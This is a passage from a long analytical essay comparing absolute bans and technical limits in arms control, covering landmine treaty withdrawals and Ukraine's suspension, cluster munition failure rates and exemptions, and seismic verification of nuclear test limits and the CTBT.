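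A British-based specialist who studied the photographs thought the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia had suggested that floods or erosion could make old mines look new, but he did not find it credible that a flood would clean a mine and then bury it again. Thailand asked for clarification under the convention on 24 July, and Cambodia replied through the Secretary-General in October, but this did not settle the dispute. On 10 November a mine wounded two more Thai soldiers, and Thailand suspended a peace agreement that President Trump had overseen, according to a photo caption in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025).

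Mines are therefore ambiguous evidence of a breach in a way that poison gas seldom is, because a mine can injure a soldier forty years after another army buried it. Under an absolute ban on laying mines, a single find would prove a breach only where the land was already free of mines. Even so, the two countries disputed only whether the mines were old or new. Under the CCW rules, they could also have argued about fences, timers and warnings.

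### States outside the ban

Russia is the clearest test of Amended Protocol II on its own, because the protocol has bound it throughout its invasion of Ukraine. Russian forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, in what ICBL-CMC calls the most widespread use in decades. Posts by Russian soldiers show drones dropping several of these types, including the PMN-4, a pressure mine for which ICBL-CMC lists no self-destruct mechanism. If it has none, dropping it from a drone breaks the protocol's rule that any anti-personnel mine dropped from an aircraft must destroy itself. Human Rights Watch has also verified footage of Russian drones dropping small PFM-1 mines in residential areas of Kherson, and the protocol prohibits aiming mines at civilians.

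Russia has continued to lay mines without leaving Amended Protocol II or claiming to suspend it. Under the protocol, the other parties can do little about this beyond discussing it.

American policy has moved towards the ban and away from it more than once. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992. President Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, and President Trump lifted that limit in 2020. President Biden restored it in June 2022 and promised not to help others do what the Ottawa Convention forbids, except in Korea, but his government gave anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024.

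The two treaties set different rules for the mines the United States sent to Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers have posted pictures of American artillery shells that each scatter 36 small mines, which self-destruct after a set time. If the mines meet the limits on failures, Amended Protocol II lets the United States supply them to Ukraine, which is also a party, and lets Ukraine fire them at Russian troops. The Ottawa Convention forbids Ukraine even to accept them.

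The ban has had some influence on governments that have not joined. The UN General Assembly votes each year on a resolution supporting the convention, and the number of states in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024. More than a dozen states voted for the resolution before joining the convention. But 13 states abstained year after year, including the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and both Koreas, and in 2024 Russia, which had previously abstained, cast the only vote against. Singapore votes in favour but has said that a blanket ban "may be counterproductive" because states have a right to arm themselves for legitimate defence.

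### Five departures

Until 2025 no state had left the Ottawa Convention. On 18 March that year the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, citing a growing military threat to the NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced the same intention on 1 April. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions. All five states gave the six months' notice that the convention requires, so they withdrew lawfully.

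Their own generals had recently said that they could manage without mines. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical and necessary capability, and in October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic states in a public statement of support for the convention. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, opposed withdrawal, saying that mines add only a little to other obstacles, do not work well against mechanised infantry, and need soldiers to watch them day and night. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that a study by his staff had found no current need to leave.

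No published military study explains the change. Finland completed a review in March 2025 but kept it secret, and its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat. The governments may have been responding to the war in Ukraine, where dense minefields slowed the 2023 counteroffensive, or they may have wanted to look resolute. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will start making anti-personnel mines.

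The UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross, a group of African states and at least 22 parties expressed concern. Some of their objections were about civilians, since mines laid in a war can take decades to clear. Austria also worried about the effect on other laws of war. Such rules do little in the circumstances they were written for if states keep them only until they feel threatened. The border states reply that Russia, the enemy they fear, never accepted the ban. British and French reservations to the 1925 gas protocol covered such a case, but the Ottawa Convention permits no reservations and binds a party whatever its enemy does.

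### Ukraine's suspension

If a party is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. Rather than withdraw, Ukraine notified the United Nations on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the convention until the end of its war with Russia.

By then there was a good deal of evidence that Ukraine was using mines. Human Rights Watch had reported that Ukrainian rockets scattered PFM mines around the occupied city of Izium in 2022, injuring or killing at least 11 civilians, and a UN commission thought such use likely. During 2025 Ukrainian and Russian soldiers showed 3D-printed mines dropped by drones, a home-made device with four tripwires, and the American artillery mines. A Ukrainian commander told the newspaper *Le Monde* about mines his unit called "ginger cookies". In June 2025 Ukraine still told the other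 parties that it was complying and was investigating the reports. It declared the suspension a month later.

Ukraine's legal case rests on Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty if circumstances essential to its consent have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Ukraine says it accepted the mine ban because it relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It argues that Russia's invasion removed the basis for its consent.

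ICBL-CMC, drawing on an analysis by Human Rights Watch, rejects unilateral pauses during war for three reasons. The words "under any circumstances" cover war as well as peace. The convention bars reservations and bars withdrawal during a conflict, so a unilateral pause would let a state do what both provisions exist to prevent. Governments that negotiate a ban on a weapon of war cannot plausibly claim that they did not foresee war.

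The campaigners' weakest argument is that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention makes Article 62 inapplicable in wartime. Article 73 says only that the Convention does not prejudge questions that arise from an outbreak of hostilities, which leaves them to other rules of law. The argument from the text of the mine ban is much stronger, because a clause that blocks withdrawal in wartime would have almost no effect if it did not also block suspension.

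Despite the suspension, Ukraine must still follow some rules on mines because it remains a party to Amended Protocol II. For example, it could not lawfully drop an improvised mine from a drone if the mine had no reliable means of destroying itself.

### Would a looser rule have held?

The five withdrawals support a familiar criticism of absolute rules, that states obey them until the pressure becomes too great and then abandon them entirely, when a more flexible rule would have kept them as members. Under a graduated regime, Estonia could have stored mines with timers or planned fenced minefields along its border. The Ottawa Convention left it no lawful way to do either except withdrawal. The ministers were asking for an option that they might never use, and a narrow exception for marked border minefields might have satisfied them.

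The ban on leaving in wartime makes the problem worse. A government that thinks it may be at war in five years has to leave before the fighting starts, when its need for mines is still uncertain. This helps explain why Finland withdrew without an immediate threat. Ukraine, which waited, had to choose between obeying the rule, breaking it and inventing a legal way around it.

But flexibility has drawbacks too. The convention lets parties extend the deadline for clearing land, and no party has had to leave because it could not finish. However, extension requests have become routine, and most affected states were still clearing land when the 2025 goal passed. A flexible deadline can therefore turn an obligation into a distant aspiration. The deadline for destroying stocks cannot be extended, and Greece and Ukraine missed it. Greece has remained a member in breach for more than seventeen years,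 so a rigid rule can lead to quiet non-compliance as well as to withdrawal.

Russia's conduct under Amended Protocol II is the more serious problem for the criticism. The protocol's looser rules kept Russia as a party, along with China, India, Pakistan and the United States, none of which has joined the ban. Yet when Russia wanted to use mines on a large scale in this war, it used them in ways that even those rules forbid, including in residential streets. No party had to withdraw from the protocol, because it did not constrain any of them much.

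With a border exception in the Ottawa Convention, the five states could also have kept their old mines before 2025, and other states would have kept theirs too. When the five decided to leave, they had no stocks left apart from training mines, and they now have to buy or make new ones. Finland, which in 2012 was one of the last countries in the European Union to join, might have joined sooner with such an exception, though it would have given up less.

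Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the ban but are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so their new mines must be detectable and must either destroy themselves or stay behind a guarded fence. The technical standard that campaigners found too weak in 1996 therefore still limits states that leave the ban. Neither treaty was designed for this purpose, but a state that leaves an absolute rule does less damage if a graduated one still binds it.

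Pressure does not always lead states to leave the convention. In June 2025 Norway, which also borders Russia, was among the parties that objected to the withdrawals. Lebanon, which Israel was shelling in the spring of 2026, has joined since November 2025. After Lebanon's accession and the five withdrawals, the convention has 162 parties.

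## Cluster munitions: a failure-rate limit and a prohibition

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value it against troops and vehicles spread over open ground, where one cluster shell can replace many ordinary ones. Some bomblets always fail to explode, and these stay where they land and can kill people years later, as landmines do. Between 2008 and 2011 governments tried both a technical limit and a total ban, as they had with mines.

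The number of bomblets dropped matters more than how often they fail. Grethe Østern of the charity Norwegian People's Aid compares ordinary bombs with cluster bombs in *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*. If 5% of 500 ordinary bombs fail, 25 unexploded bombs remain. If an air force drops 500 American CBU-87 cluster bombs, each holding 202 bomblets, the same failure rate leaves 5,050 unexploded bomblets.

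Laos has the worst legacy of cluster munitions. American aircraft dropped about 270 million submunitions there between 1964 and 1973, and some 80 million failed to explode, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026). The national clearance agency has dealt with about 2.08 million items of ordnance since 1996. At that pace it would need more than a thousand years to deal with 80 million.

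### The one per cent limit

In June 2008 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The limit counted only bomblets that failed after arming and applied across all the conditions in which the army meant to use the weapon.

Manufacturers did not produce replacements in time. Only one American weapon, an air-dropped bomb that releases heat-seeking warheads against vehicles, was reputed to meet the limit, and researchers later found failed warheads in Yemen. In November 2017 Gates's successors dropped the deadline. The new policy let commanders approve the older munitions until the armed forces had enough better ones, and it set no date for replacing them. The 1% limit was only national policy, so the Pentagon could lift it without anyone else's consent.

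The United States also sought an international technical standard in the CCW. The political scientist Jennifer Erickson explains in *Changing History?* that sceptical governments argued better technology could make the weapon less indiscriminate, and that the CCW's consensus rule gave them more control over the result. By 2011 the negotiators had a draft protocol that banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed later ones with at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct device. States could delay complying with the safeguard rule for up to twelve years.

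American officials said the draft would have put about a third of their stockpile off limits at once. Some fifty states, many of them already parties to the total ban, blocked it at the CCW review conference in November 2011. They objected that the draft would give legal cover to weapons that the ban prohibited. Supporters replied that it would have bound large military powers that were never going to join the ban.

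### Duds in Lebanon

By 2011 there was good evidence about how well self-destruct devices worked. In the 34-day war of 2006 Israel fired an estimated 4 million submunitions at southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon*. They included the M85, an Israeli bomblet made with and without a self-destruct device. Norwegian People's Aid recalled that manufacturers' test results, which showed failure rates as low as 1%, had persuaded Norway and other countries to buy it.

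Norway's government allowed only cluster munitions with failure rates below 1%. After one set of tests gave a rate of 2.04%, the defence minister ordered new tests in the autumn of 2006. The army ran them on a fenced, nearly flat field of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded the time and position of each detonation. Southern Lebanon, by contrast, has terraces, orchards and villages, and soft soil or branches can cushion a bomblet enough to stop its fuze from working.

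*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) studied how the bomblet had performed in combat and concluded that about 10% had probably failed. The Israeli shells held 49 or 63 M85s each, so a 10% failure rate would leave about five or six duds per shell. The 10% figure may be too low. Dawn (2008) reported that the study covered only munitions that had released their load properly, and quoted an estimate closer to 40%.

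A back-up self-destruct device greatly improves reliability only if it usually works when the main fuze fails. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, only 1% of bomblets should remain unexploded. But if a bomblet falls badly and never arms, both mechanisms may fail. If the failures usually coincide in this way, the overall failure rate stays close to 10%.

The measured failure rate also depends on which duds the tester counts. Norwegian military researchers long believed that unarmed M85 duds were harmless and designed tests to prove it, but the duds exploded when the researchers disturbed them, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate*. The American limit excluded bomblets that had never armed, so a weapon could meet it and still leave many dangerous duds.

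A true 1% failure rate would not have solved the problem either. In 2025 Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study to answer renewed claims about reliable submunitions. In its *Notice of Re-release*, it calculated that a 1% rate would still have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

### Why an enemy cannot check a percentage

To work out a failure rate, an enemy would need to know how many bomblets the attacker fired and how many failed. Only the attacker knows how many were fired, and the duds may lie on ground that both armies are fighting over.

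Even in Lebanon, where clearance teams could work freely after the war, estimates of the failure rate varied widely. Counts published by Human Rights Watch show that the teams had cleared 139,638 submunitions of five main types by January 2008, or 3.5% of the 4 million fired. An early estimate of up to a million duds implies a rate of up to 25%. A witness told Canadian members of parliament that the UN was talking about 40%, but found that figure hard to believe (openparliament.ca).

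Suppose one army fires 200 shells, each with 49 bomblets, at another. A 1% failure rate, the limit, would leave 98 duds, and a 10% rate would leave 980. The defenders, working under fire, find 98. If those are all the duds, the attacker kept to the limit, but if they are only one in ten, it exceeded the limit tenfold. The attacker can also claim that it fired 400 shells, which would double the number of duds allowed.

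A single dud does not show that a shell broke a 1% limit, because a 49-bomblet shell that exactly meets the limit leaves at least one dud about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99^49). Five duds from one shell would be strong evidence, since a compliant shell would leave five or more less than once in 7,000 firings. But armies fire shells in salvos and their bomblets mix on the ground, so the defenders would seldom know which shell a dud came from.

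Cambodia's experience with Thailand shows how little a country under attack can establish about the weapons fired at it. According to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), a Cambodian official said that Thai forces had fired 6 to 7 million submunitions, including M85s, into Cambodia in 2025, which would be more than Israel fired in Lebanon. Thai firing records might confirm or refute the figure, but counting duds in Cambodian fields could not.

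### What the ban leaves out

Norway gave up on a failure-rate limit and led negotiations outside the CCW for a ban. In May 2008, in Dublin, more than a hundred states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Parties promise never under any circumstances to use, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons. Some governments had wanted an exemption for bomblets that destroy themselves. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Dawn that "in our experience, they don't, they fail", and that evidence from Lebanon had helped defeat the exemption.

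The ban nevertheless depends on technical criteria. A munition with explosive submunitions falls outside the definition if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- The design of each one lets it detect and engage a single target.
- Each one has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each one also has an electronic feature that makes it inert.

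Two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, meet these conditions. Each releases two submunitions that search for an armoured vehicle as they descend. Erickson describes the definition as a compromise that kept a comprehensive ban while letting technically advanced states develop more precise weapons. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' draft *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026) describes all cluster munitions as prohibited "without exceptions". It can do so because the treaty does not define the exempt weapons as cluster munitions. This fits Scharre and Lamberth's suspicion that the public remembers a simple ban while soldiers follow a detailed rule.

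The exemption has caused much less dispute than the 1% limit, partly because an expert can check its conditions on a single captured shell by counting the submunitions, weighing them and looking for the electronics. The expert doesn't need to know how many shells the enemy fired. It might be harder to judge whether a sensor really picks out a single target, but a bomblet that weighs a few hundred grams, like the M85, fails the weight test anyway. No popular weapon is close to the exemption's boundary, where an army might be tempted to stretch the rule.

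Safeguard failures in the exempt weapons also do less harm. At a 10% failure rate, a shell with two submunitions leaves on average one dud for every five shells. An M85 shell with 49 bomblets would leave about one dud for every two shells even if it met the 1% standard. The treaty sets no reliability test for the exempt weapons, and one is hardly necessary while they carry so few submunitions.

### Stockpiles and use

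All parties that declared stocks have destroyed them. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' latest annual survey, 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions holding 179 million submunitions. Six parties keep small numbers of live ones for research and training.

Britain is the best example of a state that gave up weapons it wanted. It fired about 100,000 M85s around Basra in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and its negotiators first tried to exempt the M85 from the ban. Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled military objections during the Dublin conference, and Britain then destroyed its stock. In 2021 it reported that it had found and destroyed some it had overlooked.

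Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by a party to the ban since 2008. As with mines, much of this record reflects who joined, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not.

Mali, a party since 2010, may become the first exception. Someone used cluster munitions in the north of the country in May 2026, but the campaigners could not establish who. Mine Action Review, a research group that tracks clearance, thinks that Mali may have received them from Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports its army. The group argues that Mali would be in breach even if the Russians fired them, because a party is responsible for foreign forces it contracts. A ban makes it easy to tell that a forbidden weapon has been used, but it can still be hard to tell who used it.

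Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which belongs to the convention, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Thailand had regularly voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, yet its armed forces confirmed using the weapon against Cambodia. A government's vote for the resolution is therefore weak evidence of what its army will do in a border war. In December 2025 the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joining Russia.

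Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and leftover bomblets caused 117. A failure-rate limit addresses only the bomblets that fail to explode, so even a dud rate of zero would have prevented at most about one in nine of the casualties.

### American shells for Ukraine

In July 2023 President Biden approved sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, using a legal waiver because Congress had barred exports of types with a failure rate above 1%. The Pentagon put the rate for the shells at no more than 2.35%. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, published by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, gives at least 20% as a more realistic figure for the bomblets inside, based on the charity's clearance work elsewhere. One of the shells, the M864, holds 72 bomblets, so it would leave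 fewer than two duds at the Pentagon's rate and at least 14 at the charity's.

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) lists at least seven US transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Neither country is a party to the convention, so neither breached it. It is harder to say whether parties along the transfer route did. German journalists reported in 2024 that some of the shells had come from an American depot in Germany, which is a party.

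The convention forbids parties to transfer cluster munitions, "directly or indirectly", or to help anyone else do so. It does not mention transit, and parties disagree about whether letting an ally's munitions cross their territory counts as help. Another article lets parties take part in military operations with states that still use the weapon. The wording on use and possession is absolute, but each government judges for itself whether its conduct counts as assistance.

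Further deliveries may test that rule. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, including one from Bulgaria, which is a party to the convention. Greece reportedly planned another shipment through the Czech Republic, also a party, but the campaigners could not confirm that it took place.

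### Lithuania and the conference in Laos

Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions in September 2024, citing national security, and left on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to leave a multilateral treaty banning a whole class of conventional weapons. Nine months later it left the mine ban as well. Lithuania had never had cluster munitions and would have to buy them before it could use any.

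The CCW's technical rules on mines still bind Lithuania, but no equivalent rule limits which cluster munitions it may buy, because states did not adopt the 2011 draft protocol. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, but it would have let Lithuania buy shells filled with self-destructing M85 submunitions.

The convention now has 112 parties. Three states joined between the 2021 review conference and the one in Laos in September 2026. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) reports that no party formally complained about another's compliance during the review period, but it notes unverified reports of use on members' territory. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that delegates in Laos heard new allegations of use and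 agreed a five-year action plan. In their draft political declaration, governments regretted Lithuania's withdrawal and promised to work to prevent others.

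## Nuclear tests: a yield limit and a zero limit

A numerical limit on nuclear tests is much easier to check than a limit on the share of bomblets that fail to explode. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a government can use seismometers to estimate its size from thousands of kilometres away, while an army under fire can hardly work out how many of an enemy's bomblets failed. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, a 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, and a 1996 treaty, which is still not in force, bans all nuclear tests. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

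### The ban that left out the underground

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers expected, and the fallout gave 23 Japanese fishermen radiation sickness. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a total ban in 1958.

By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it would accept, and as Daley points out, no technical expert had derived either one. The talks on a total ban failed, and the treaty of August 1963 banned tests only in the air, outer space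 and the sea.

Outsiders could monitor the atmosphere, space and the oceans without anyone's permission. Satellites can detect the flash of an explosion in the air, and the sensors that navies use to find submarines can detect one under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, are not known to have tested in those places since it took effect in 1963. France and China did not join and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Few doubts about compliance remain. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion, and experts still disagree about what it was. The treaty also forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, and Washington and Moscow accused each other of breaking that clause.

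The partial ban kept fallout out of the air but did not reduce the number of tests. According to *Summing Up*, a guide to the 1996 treaty by the American physicist Hafemeister, the five recognised nuclear powers had carried out 2,045 tests by 1996, including 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union.

### Estimating a yield from a distance

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test weapons above 150 kilotons. To check this, each side had to detect an event, show that it was an explosion, and measure it. An explosion pushes on the rock equally in all directions, while an earthquake comes from two blocks of rock sliding past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how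 analysts then got from the waves to a yield. They used this formula:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is the seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of how strongly the ground moved, and Y is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants that scientists fit to explosions of known size, almost all of which were American or French. The American formula assumed the geology of the Nevada test site.

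The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits waves well, so the same bomb gave a stronger signal there. Seismologists estimated the difference by comparing waves that pass through the deep rock with waves that travel along the earth's surface and largely avoid the hot zone. They found that the two sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. One widely used correction was 0.35, which means that the same explosion moved the ground about 2.2 times as far if it took place in Kazakhstan.

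Suppose the Soviet Union explodes exactly 150 kilotons, and an analyst reads the signal on the Nevada curve with no correction. The analyst will overestimate log Y by 0.35 divided by B. The US government classified its values of A and B, but A cancels out, and seismologists commonly put B between 0.75 and 0.9. If B is 0.8, the error in log Y is about 0.44, so the lawful test looks like one of about 410 kilotons, roughly 2.7 times its actual yield. The estimate is about 440 kilotons if B is 0.75 and about 370 if B is 0.9.

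The United States did apply a correction and raised it several times as evidence accumulated, but a correction that was too small could still make a lawful test look illegal. With a correction of 0.2 instead of 0.35, the same explosion would appear to be about 230 kilotons.

### The accusation of 1987

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. The physicist Gerald Marsh and the geophysicist Jack Evernden replied in *Physics Today* that year that mistaken yield estimates had led to false claims of cheating, and the evidence mostly supports them. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above it. This is what one would expect if both countries tested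 up to the limit, since about half the tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure a little high. With a correction of 0.35, the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons.

The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, which did look suspicious. Some American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then broken it. Others thought it had moved its bigger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

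Measurement error also gave countries less opportunity to cheat than American officials implied. The officials described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, and told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that two such tests had about one chance in 1,600 of both doing so. A country could exploit a consistent error, such as an excessive correction for geology, but not a random one, which was as likely to make a test look too big as too small.

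Still, because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The congressional study compared the problem to policing a speed limit, and suggested that only a measurement of about 180 or 190 kilotons would show that a violation had probably occurred. In 1974 American officials had accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two, but by 1987 they wanted 1.3, the claimed accuracy of a new on-site method they were proposing.

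The new method used an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and a larger explosion crushes it faster. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests this way. The two countries had agreed on yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the Soviet test at 113 kilotons from its seismic waves alone, using curves that seismologists had already worked out. A properly corrected estimate from far away was therefore plausible for a lawful test.

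In 1990 the two governments added a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. It let each side inspect the other's tests above 35 kilotons, measure those above 50 kilotons on site, and use seismic stations on the other's territory. Both countries then ratified the treaty, and it took effect that December. The limit thus gained strong verification sixteen years after the treaty was signed, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so American inspectors never used the protocol on a Soviet test.

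### How small is zero?

The United States stopped testing in 1992. In August 1995 it and France backed a ban on tests of any yield, and in September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3. The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. During the negotiations the nuclear powers discussed thresholds from a few pounds of TNT to hundreds of tons, and they settled on zero partly because any other number would have been hard to agree on. Weapons laboratories still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives to study how it behaves. If each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one other atom to split, the chain reaction dies out. Scientists call such an experiment subcritical, and the United States regards it as lawful. If the average rises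 above one, the reaction grows, and the United States considers the experiment a violation even if it releases no more energy than a few grams of TNT.

A distant seismometer cannot show whether an experiment crossed that line, because the experiment's conventional explosives may release far more energy than the plutonium does. Even a total ban therefore needs a technical definition of what counts as a test, and governments can suspect one another of using a looser one.

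The treaty's monitoring network also has a detection threshold, although a low one. The CTBTO, which runs the network, says it can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more anywhere, and smaller ones in some regions. The network recorded all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably below one kiloton. Individual stations can detect smaller explosions, as in 1985, when instruments in Norway clearly picked up a 250-ton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away.

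A state can hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which spreads the pressure over more rock and muffles the seismic waves. This is called decoupling. At low frequencies it can make the signal up to 70 times smaller, so a one-kiloton blast that would normally register at a magnitude of about 4 registers at about 2, the same as many small earthquakes and quarry blasts. The Office of Technology Assessment thought decoupling was feasible for a few kilotons, with effort and expense, but unworkable above 10 kilotons because nobody could secretly dig a big enough cavity. In 1988 it saw no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably identify muffled tests below 1 or 2 kilotons. Methods have improved since, but there will always be some yield below which tests can't be reliably identified.

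It is uncertain how much a country could gain by cheating below the floor. In 1995 a panel of scientists advising the US government concluded that continued testing below 500 tons would do little to assure the quality of American weapons. But China, which has carried out 45 tests, might learn more from small ones than the United States, which has carried out more than a thousand.

### The charges against Russia and China

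Since 2019 American officials have said that Russia probably does not keep to the zero standard. In 2020 the State Department also raised concerns about activity at Lop Nor, China's test site. Both countries denied testing, and the United States published little evidence.

The charges became more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China rejected the accusation. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. American officials then pointed to a signal of magnitude 2.75 at a station in Kazakhstan. The CTBTO confirmed that the station had recorded two very small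 events, twelve seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause with confidence from those data alone.

The network's finding neither confirms nor refutes the American charge. A muffled test of a few hundred tons might well produce a signal that weak, but so might something harmless. The United States may have other intelligence it has not released.

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test (Trevithick, 2026).

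President Trump has used the charges to justify a possible return to testing. In October 2025 he ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear, because the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear warheads, and it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought he meant missiles, according to the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025). The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Russia, which withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty in 2023, also threatened to resume testing. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still warning against a resumption at the end of August 2026, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). No state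 is known to have carried out a full-scale nuclear test since North Korea in 2017.

Reciprocity helps explain why. *Experts*, a Defense News article by Losey (2025), reports that specialists agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has the most test data, so it has the least to gain from a new round.

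### Two kinds of doubt

Both the 150-kiloton limit and the total ban led to American accusations that seismology alone could not settle. In 1987 the dispute was about the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Analysts had more than 200 explosions to study as a group, and both sides could use the lawful tests to calibrate their instruments. In 2026 the dispute is about whether a nuclear explosion happened at all. Because China may not test, American scientists have no lawful test at Lop Nor to measure for comparison.

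The ban leaves much less room for undetected cheating. Under the limit, a test could exceed 150 kilotons by 30 or 40 kilotons before measurements gave good evidence of a breach. Under the ban, a test might escape detection only below about half a kiloton, or below a few kilotons if the tester uses a cavity. Developing a new hydrogen bomb would take larger explosions than that. But laboratories still want to carry out experiments below that size, and any nuclear explosion, however small, breaks the ban.

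The United States and the Soviet Union could have combined the two approaches. The Office of Technology Assessment described a treaty under which they would start with a limit of about 10 kilotons, build the stations needed to monitor lower yields, and reduce the limit as experience showed what the stations could detect. Governments chose zero instead. With that limit, they can at least use better instruments to detect smaller banned tests without renegotiating the rule.

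On-site inspection is meant to deal with what remains. Any party to the 1996 treaty could request an inspection, which would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed. This is a stricter requirement than the Chemical Weapons Convention sets for a challenge inspection. But no inspection is possible until the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology. Nine have not ratified, among them the United States, Russia and China. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 states have ratified in total and that Moscow blames Washington for the delay.

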